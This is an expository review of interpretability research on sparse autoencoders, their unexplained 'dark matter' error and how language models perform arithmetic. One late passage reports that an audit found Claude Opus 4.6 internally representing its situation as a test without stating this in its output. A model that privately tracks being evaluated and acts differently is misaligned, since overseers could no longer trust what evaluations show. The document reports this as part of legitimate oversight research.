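### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers can't find them by looking at one neuron or dimension at a time. The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the form

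x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction, b a constant vector and dᵢ the direction of entry i. The learned vector eᵢ and number cᵢ determine when the entry is active. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so most entries stay at zero. The dictionary's width is its number of entries, and its sparsity is usually measured as the average number active on a token. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and between 10 and 150 active entries per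 token.

Researchers usually call the dictionary entries features too, although they are only estimates of what the model represents. Even wide dictionaries do not reconstruct all of the model's activity.

### How often features are active

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often features fire in three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 to 65,000 entries. Over most of the range, frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2, so a feature ranked ten times lower fired 10 to 16 times less often. The least-used features fired even more rarely than the power law predicts. At the other extreme, typically 0.02% to 0.04% of features fired more than 90% of the time in the dictionaries that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared.

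The rare end of this curve is the least reliable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, under standard training, the learning signal for an isolated feature shrinks in proportion to its firing frequency. In an experiment on synthetic data with Zipf-like frequencies, *Position* (2025) found that separately trained dictionaries agreed less on rare features than on common ones. The steep drop among the least-used features may therefore partly reflect how dictionaries learn, as well as how often the model uses its own features.

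### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead: they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead | Alive features | Features for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
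| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Larger dictionaries also have features for concepts that smaller ones lack. For example, a group of earthquake features appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the smallest.

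Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts were missing, Templeton and colleagues searched for features representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all four, a concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had a feature. The chance of having a feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

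Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) offer a simple explanation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If each feature is either present or absent, adding an entry for it lowers the dictionary's loss in proportion to the feature's frequency, so a dictionary with N entries does best by covering the N most frequent features. Under Zipf's law, the Nth most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to 1/N, which matches the pattern in Claude.

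If the pattern continues, finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion alive features. Gemma Scope 2's widest dictionaries, at about a million entries, are far too small to test this. Even when a concept has no feature of its own, a combination of other features may carry the information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which would together identify New York City.

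*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Of these features, 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common tokens, 66.5% were for tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", and 27.8% were for rarer tokens. But the groups contain very different numbers of tokens. Per thousand tokens in the vocabulary, the shares are about 5.7%, 7.4% and 0.7%, so the main result is still that rare tokens seldom have their own feature.

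*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested whether generated text could activate a chosen feature. The best of eight attempts succeeded about 89% of the time for a dictionary of 131,000 features. For a dictionary of 2 million features, the success rate was lower, even among the quarter of sampled features that fire most often. This may be because the larger dictionary's features are narrower, but the experiment did not test that.

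### Why the number of features is hard to pin down

Splitting makes it hard to count a model's features. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the shape that the addition network uses for numbers. Two coordinates describe any such point exactly, but the autoencoders kept lowering their loss slightly by dividing the circle into narrower arcs, each with its own entry. They used dozens of entries for the circle before the loss stopped falling.

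A dictionary could therefore use most of its width on a few common, continuous features and never reach the rare ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million entries covered only 3 million features because a single continuous feature took up nearly all the remaining entries. It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped subdividing early. In Claude, larger dictionaries kept reaching rarer concepts, which is also some evidence against an extreme version of the problem.

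### Three meanings of "weak"

Researchers may call a feature weak because it is rarely active, has a small activation, or has little effect on the output. A feature often has one of these properties without the others.

*ContextBench* (2025) lists a feature that responds to Danish text among its low-density features, which for the Gemma dictionaries are those active less than 0.1% of the time. Such a feature may still be large and important whenever the text is in Danish, but an average over ordinary English text would hardly reflect it.

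Features that activate strongly on some inputs often activate weakly on others. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly on references to the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The weak activations might represent a loose association or low confidence, or they might come from interference or a flaw in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that setting very small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, which suggests that many of these activations carry little information.

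How strongly a feature activates can also be a poor guide to its effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it should complete with "Sacramento". They then set each active feature to zero in turn. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked only 70th by activation but was among the five with the largest effect. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked.

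Many active features have no measurable effect when ablated alone. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of MLP blocks. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features. A feature with no effect is therefore not necessarily useless, since other features may be able to replace it, as with backup heads.

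### The tail inside a single behaviour

Even a narrow task can depend on a long tail of small contributions. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* measured this on the IOI task, using a copy of GPT-2 small trained further on ordinary web text. It ranked the model's 32,491 connections between heads and MLP blocks by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones, and gave the rest the values they had when the two names were swapped.

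| Connections kept | Share of all connections | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 12% | 90% |
| 8,000 | 25% | 91% |
| 16,000 | 49% | 98% |

The first 1,000 connections recover 87% of the behaviour, and the next 15,000 add 11 percentage points. Sparse autoencoder features show a similar pattern. Of the 1,612 features active at the relevant positions, 48 account for half of the estimated contribution to the answer and 343 account for 90%. The other 1,269 account for the remaining 10%.

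The length of this tail is uncertain. The results come from one set of 200 prompts, and 95% faithfulness could require between 8,000 and 16,000 connections. A copy trained on a different collection of web text reached 95% by 8,000. The ranking also ignored whether a connection helps or hurts. Circuits of 64 connections or fewer scored below zero, so a better selection might reach high faithfulness with fewer connections. Because results depend so much on the cut-off, the *MIB* (2025) benchmark compares methods by the area under the whole curve.

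Other tasks and units give much shorter tails. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When they used the individual dimensions of the MLP blocks' output instead of neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger. The neuron count is not directly comparable with the IOI figures, since 200 neurons can have nearly 20,000 connections among them. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of only 12 neurons was enough to reach 95% in a model designed as a test case for interpretability, but each circuit had to explain just one prompt.

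The modular addition network has no useful tail, since it did better with only its ten useful directions. In GPT-2 small, discarding just the lower-ranked half of the connections still removed 2% of the behaviour. The two may differ partly because each of the addition network's frequencies helps with every pair of numbers, so no part is useful only on rare inputs. Training small networks on data where how often each pattern appears follows a power law could show whether uneven occurrence is enough to produce a tail.

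The tail in the IOI task may have a different cause from the tail of rare concepts. The prompts vary in their names, places and objects, so some connections may matter a lot for a few prompts and not at all for the others, or most connections may contribute a little to every prompt. Average faithfulness is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require measuring each connection's effect on each prompt.

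## The part of a model's activity that feature dictionaries miss

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If it consists only of features too rare for current dictionaries to include, wider dictionaries will gradually capture it. If some of it can't be written as a sum of a few fixed directions, researchers will need a different method.

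### Measuring what is missing

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing x̄.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 entries on several open models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the residual was 0.280 with 32 active entries, 0.242 with 64 and 0.215 with 128, so quadrupling the number of active entries reduced the residual by less than a quarter. These figures are only a rough guide to the FVU of larger dictionaries, because the data came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the paper does not label its residuals as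 FVU. Shi and colleagues warn that "dark matter" refers to several different quantities in the literature.

A low FVU can also be misleading when one direction has much more variance than the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the measure into

FVU = w · FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. The dictionaries in that study rebuilt this direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the FVU for everything else is about FVU/(1 − w). If one direction holds 80% of the variance, a reported FVU of 0.10 means that the dictionary misses half of the rest.

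### The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error

If the dictionary has no entry for a feature, the reconstruction error should contain that feature whenever it is active. A linear map can recover the feature from the activation, provided the feature's direction doesn't overlap too much with those of other features. Errors due to missing features should therefore be at least partly predictable from the activation.

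In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well linear functions of an activation predict the reconstruction error of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, while the best linear map explained 15% to 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the dictionary. Reconstructions tend to be too short (by about 10% in Gemma), but this doesn't fully account for the map's predictions. If the map had only restored the missing length, its prediction would have had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, but the similarity was about 0.5.

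The nonlinear error is whatever the linear map can't predict. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, it stayed a roughly constant fraction of the total variance as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30, with 0.15 from linear error and 0.15 from nonlinear error. A wider dictionary with an FVU of 0.20 would still have 0.15 of nonlinear error, but its linear error would be only 0.05. In other layers the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat with width, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

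Engels and colleagues conclude that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part. Some could be in the nonlinear part, because theoretical work on superposition suggests that linear maps recover heavily overlapping features badly. But if many were there, the nonlinear part should shrink as wider dictionaries learn them, and it did not shrink in the middle layers.

Two further tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, though not by much. The first tested how well a linear function could predict a vector's squared length. If the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are each either on or off, this should work, because each active feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length. The predictions were almost perfect for whole activations, and noticeably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. In the second test,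 Engels and colleagues took an error whose two parts were about equal in size and trained a new dictionary on each part. The new dictionaries left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. Entries from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict their activity from a written description.

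When Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose. Adding back either part of the error reversed some of that increase, roughly in proportion to the part's size. In the addition network, by contrast, discarding the unexplained 5% of the variance in the output scores lowered the test loss.

Researchers have disagreed about whether dictionary errors are unusually harmful for their size. Engels and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee, who found that the errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later studies found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. A model may simply be more sensitive to the directions in which its activations normally vary.

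### What a wider dictionary buys

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fitted a formula for the reconstruction error L of dictionaries trained on GPT-4, with n entries of which k are active:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, at a rate set by the exponent α(k). The second term, B(k), is a floor that no increase in width can remove. With 50 active entries, the published constants give

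L(n, 50) = 1.68 · n^(−0.181) + 0.192

Each doubling of the width therefore removes about 12% of the first term and none of the second.

| Width n | Error above the floor | Total error | Removed by doubling n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 0.289 | 0.480 | 0.034 (7.1% of the total) |
| 16.8 million | 0.082 | 0.274 | 0.010 (3.5%) |
| 17.2 billion | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.003 (1.3%) |

The last row extrapolates to a dictionary about 500 times as wide as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. At that width, the floor makes up 89% of the error, and doubling the width would add 17 billion entries and reduce the error by 0.003.

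The floor falls slowly as the number of active entries, k, increases. The formula gives a floor of 0.192 for k = 50 and 0.170 for k = 200. It holds only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

It is hard to establish whether the floor is real, because no one can train a dictionary of unlimited width. Assuming a floor also changes the other estimates. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted error curves for three layers of Gemma 2 2B with and without a floor. Without a floor, the exponent ranged from 0.12 in one layer to 0.23 in another, which would suggest that extra width helps some layers much less than others. With a floor, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 in all three layers, and the layers differed mainly in how high the floor was.

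Insufficient training may account for some of the flattening. The widest Gemma dictionaries were trained less for their size than narrower ones, and Zaher and colleagues had to discard some measurements in which a wider dictionary did worse than a narrower one.

### Rare features and crowded tokens

Rare features are a good explanation for the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow. In Michaud and colleagues' model of features that are either present or absent, the error from missing features falls towards zero as a power law if the features' frequencies also follow a power law. If rare features were the only source of error, the error would therefore fall slowly without levelling off above zero.

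A limit on active entries can produce a floor even if every feature is a single direction. If a token involves 80 features and the dictionary may use only 50 entries, it has to leave some features out, however wide it is, unless it has entries for whole combinations of features. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features. This explanation would fit with the floor falling as k, the limit on active entries, rises.

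### Features that form curves or surfaces

Some features may take up several dimensions instead of a single direction, forming a circle or a curved surface, for example. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. The addition network represents numbers as points on circles, and researchers have found circular representations in language models too.

Four dictionary entries spaced 90 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, each entry has to cover an arc, and the worst squared error on a circle of radius 1 is sin²(π/N) for N evenly spaced entries. This error is 0.15 with 8 entries and 0.001 with 100, and it approaches zero as N grows but never reaches it.

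Surfaces with more dimensions take many more dictionary entries to cover. Halving the spacing between entries takes twice as many entries along a curve, but 2²⁰ times as many, or about a million, on a 20-dimensional surface. In practice, the error could appear to stop falling as the dictionary grows, even if unlimited width would remove it.

Michaud and colleagues also worked out when covering such surfaces would crowd out rare features. They assume that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and that the error on each feature falls as m^(−b) when m dictionary entries cover it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N if b is larger than a, but only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)) if b is smaller. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features. The total error follows a power law in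 both cases, so a smoothly falling error curve doesn't show that a dictionary is finding new features.

Dictionary entries that cover the same low-dimensional surface should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar each entry is to its nearest neighbour in dictionaries for language and vision models, but the results were inconclusive.

Zaher and colleagues looked for the effects of curvature in 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in locally and how far the activations bend away from a flat surface. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell as dictionaries widened (in the fits without a floor). Curvature and dimension together also predicted held-out blocks of layers better than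 any formula based only on a layer's depth.

They could estimate floors for only three layers in each model. In both models, layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors. That is suggestive, but three layers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Curvature and dimension rise together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces, where they could vary the two separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionaries got wider, while curvature explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The dictionaries rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

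Zaher and colleagues explain that a few active entries can span only a flat region, while the surface bends away from it. A surface of d dimensions needs d directions to follow its slope and up to d(d+1)/2 more to follow its bending. The six Gemma layers have roughly 15 to 26 local dimensions, so the maximum is 135 to 377 directions, far more than 50 active entries can supply. Zaher and colleagues argue that some error would remain even if the dictionary had unlimited entries. But Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone doesn't prove this, since more entries can approximate a curved surface more finely, as with the circle. Zaher and colleagues' conclusion leaves open whether this error persists with unlimited entries.

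The artificial surfaces show that curvature can cause this kind of error, but it is less certain that it does so in Gemma. The curvature estimate for Gemma measures how much variance a local flat fit misses as the neighbourhood grows. Many separate, straight features could produce a similar result, because more distant activations differ in more features. The estimate describes the activations as a whole and doesn't identify any particular curved feature.

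### Features that are active almost everywhere

Sparse dictionaries are designed for features that are usually absent. A feature that is active on nearly every token takes up one of the k features allowed per token each time. The previous section reported that 0.02% to 0.04% of features are this active. In a dictionary of 65,000 entries, that would be 13 to 26 features, a large part of the total allowed per token when k is 50.

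Dense activity may also lack any structure that a dictionary could use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that some components of the activations are less structured than others, and that the least structured might be random noise. Zaher and colleagues describe the supporting experiment, which compared dictionaries trained on 768-dimensional random noise with dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small. Error fell as a power of dictionary width, with an exponent of 0.04 for noise and about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, so doubling the width removed about 3% of the error for noise and 16% for GPT-2 small. The experiment shows how slowly error falls when the data is noise, but not that the activity dictionaries miss in GPT-4 is noise.

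Dense activity confined to a few directions would be easier to deal with. A linear map could predict it, so it would appear in the linear part of the error, and researchers could handle it with a separate channel outside the dictionary. Engels and colleagues suggested such a channel, partly because their fitted curves implied that some linear error would remain even in extremely wide dictionaries.

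*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar test, in which the dominant direction bypasses the dictionary. The error in the rest of the activity fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. One very strong direction therefore explains much of what the dictionary misses in Qwen, but very little in the others. The test doesn't rule out a contribution from a larger number of weaker dense directions.

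### Errors made by the dictionary itself

A sparse autoencoder selects its active entries in one quick step, and the selection may be poor. Engels and colleagues replaced that step with a slower search for the best entries, keeping the dictionary and the number of active entries the same. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed, so poor selection is unlikely to explain much of the nonlinear error, at least in the layer they tested.

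A dictionary's directions may also be wrong, which a better search can't fix. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), this can happen even when the dictionary minimises its training objective perfectly. Suppose a model has one feature for dogs and another for labradors, which is active only when the dog feature is. An optimal dictionary's entry for dogs must then include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. An optimal dictionary can also permanently omit a feature that varies widely while the existing entries are off. A stronger sparsity penalty allows more of these omissions, so the activity a dictionary misses depends on the training objective as well as on the model.

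Rare features and badly chosen entries are the easiest explanations to test, and neither seems to account for the constant nonlinear error. Curved features, noise-like activity and faulty directions remain possible. A more decisive experiment would be to train dictionaries to the same standard on activations with known mixtures of rare, curved and dense features, then check which mixture reproduces both the error floor and the split between linear and nonlinear error.

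### What an incomplete dictionary can explain

When researchers use dictionary features to trace how a model reaches an answer, they have to include the activity those features miss as an error term they can't interpret. Engels and colleagues tried to explain this term in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using dictionaries for the components that feed into it. Each dictionary explained only 6% to 10% of the error.

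An FVU of 0.2 means that the dictionary reconstructs 80% of the variance in the model's activity, not that researchers understand 80% of the model. They still have to interpret the entries and work out how they interact. The lack of an entry for a concept is especially weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the model may represent it in the activity that the dictionary misses.

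In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team has moved away from that aim and now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

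Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult, but several of his reasons for the decision concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Some models have also behaved badly in ways that need investigating. The decision therefore reflects a judgment about which work is most useful now, more than one about whether the dark matter can ever be explained.

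One newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. A sentence can express combinations and degrees that a short list of fixed directions can't. But training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, and the method still misses whatever part of the activation the second copy fails to rebuild.

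Other researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, which together account for an MLP block's output with no reconstruction error and so leave no dark matter there. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers who use neurons still have to explain what each one does and how attention heads move information between positions.

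## Arithmetic by many heuristics or by one algorithm

Simple arithmetic is one of the few tasks for which researchers have tried to explain both the neurons and the attention heads. It also allows a fairly direct comparison with the addition network. On one account, a language model answers sums by combining many neurons, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers. On a rival account, it turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles, much as the addition network does.

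The evidence comes from open models, mostly GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which had to answer without written working. In most of the experiments the answer is one token, so the model produces it in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). The findings therefore don't imply limits on what current models can do when they reason in writing or use a calculator.

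### From 226 − 68 to 158

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces how Llama3-8B processes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model represents each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so this prompt has four tokens and its answer has one.

The first MLP block adds information about each number at that number's own position. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from 226, one from the minus sign and one from 68. Subtraction needs only three more heads. The MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards do the rest of the computation, and layer 16 is also the first layer where a linear classifier could read the right answer from the activations.

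Many neurons in these later blocks respond to a simple pattern and raise the logits of answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder, as when the result is divisible by 8, or to a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics.

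A few heuristics together can pick out the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for 130 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Then 158 gains 3, and no other number gains more than 2. Some neurons respond to only one of the two inputs, for example when the first number is even. These neurons often don't raise the logits of fitting answers directly, and they seem to supply information to later neurons.

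When Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later MLP blocks, about 1.5% of the total. Faithfulness here compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit of any token, unlike the measure used for the name circuit, so a circuit can score well even if it ranks a wrong answer slightly higher.

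Nikankin and colleagues then silenced all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On prompts that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They say the damage was only partial because some neurons fire on only some of the prompts that fit their pattern, and because other heuristics still support the right answer. In another test, they silenced, for each prompt, neurons whose heuristics fit that prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit.

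A shortage of heuristics doesn't seem to cause the model's wrong sums. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had, on average, more neurons whose heuristics fit the sum. But together those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less, either because some did not fire or because their outputs favoured the right answer too weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the heuristics develop, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. On average, the neurons that would remain until the end already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier steps. Silencing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism. The addition network, by contrast, memorised its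 examples before it generalised. The comparison is limited because the first copy they studied could already do some arithmetic, and even the finished model answered only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly.

### What counts as a heuristic

An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. If a heuristic covers k prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts a match if the heuristic covers at least 60% of them. For neurons that promote answers directly, it instead ranks prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the right answer's logit.

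No one knows the true role of each neuron, so Nikankin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches it would produce. This threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About 9% of the subtractions they used have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron with an unrelated pattern would score about 0.09 on the heuristic for that range. Half begin with an even number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on the heuristic for even first numbers.

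A match can also be quite inaccurate. For example, suppose a neuron fires only when the first number is a multiple of 4. Those prompts fill half the places in its top k for "the first number is even". If the remaining places go to other prompts at random, a third of those prompts will also have an even first number, so the total score is 0.67. The neuron therefore counts as a detector of even numbers, although it does not fire for half of them.

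The categories are also easy to match. Nikankin and colleagues defined them after looking at the neurons' activity, and allowed a neuron to match several. The remainders alone provide 83 patterns, each of which can apply to the first number, the second number or the result, for a total of 249 possible matches. The 91% is therefore good evidence that most of the important neurons have recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that these particular rules describe them accurately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that human ideas about arithmetic shaped the categories.

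The experiments that silenced neurons depend less on the exact labels. But the neurons were chosen partly because they were active on the relevant prompts, and removing them would probably hurt the model's performance whatever they compute. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the output of its assigned rule, as Nanda and colleagues did for the addition network.

### Numbers on a helix

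The rival account began with Fourier features, which are wave-like features that repeat at a fixed interval, or period, as numbers increase. A feature with period 10, for instance, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied them in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition and in models given worked examples in the prompt. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), MLP layers use features with long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use features with short periods to work out remainders. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

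Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a complete algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations for single numbers had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, plus a component that grew roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because the number system is decimal, and modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

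a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one period, this describes a helix, in which the number's position moves round a circle and along a line as the number increases. There are four circles when four periods are used, but still only one line. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way round the period-10 circle and two fifths of the way round the period-5 circle. All four periods divide 100, so 58 and 158 are at the same point on every circle and differ only in their position on the line.

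To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit in GPT-J at the best layer. It also gives the results for substituting the real activation, an approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

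| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix's directions from the activations does about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The helix does worse on the last two tasks, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

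Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using the same Clock algorithm as the addition network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits. With all but about 1% of the neurons mean-ablated, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the remaining neurons' inputs with fitted sums of periodic and linear terms preserved about 75% of the performance. A similar replacement in the addition network did not reduce accuracy.

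The largest gap in this account is how the model performs the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that certain blocks take in helices for a and b and output a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the step that combines them. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but the Pizza algorithm shows that a network can start from circles and add in another way. The helix for a + b explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

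They also tested why a model might use circles rather than a line. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Consecutive numbers are so close together on the line that a small error can change the answer, whereas on the period-2 circle they are at opposite points.

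In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later used stricter criteria to decide whether such shapes matter in the same three models. At the equals sign, they examined quantities such as the carry, the digits of the answer and the sum of a column. For each, they asked whether they could read it from the activations, what shape its values formed, whether the shape remained well supported after they removed related quantities, and whether removing the shape changed the output. The best-supported shapes were mostly helices whose radius changes with the number, which refines the earlier account more than it contradicts it.

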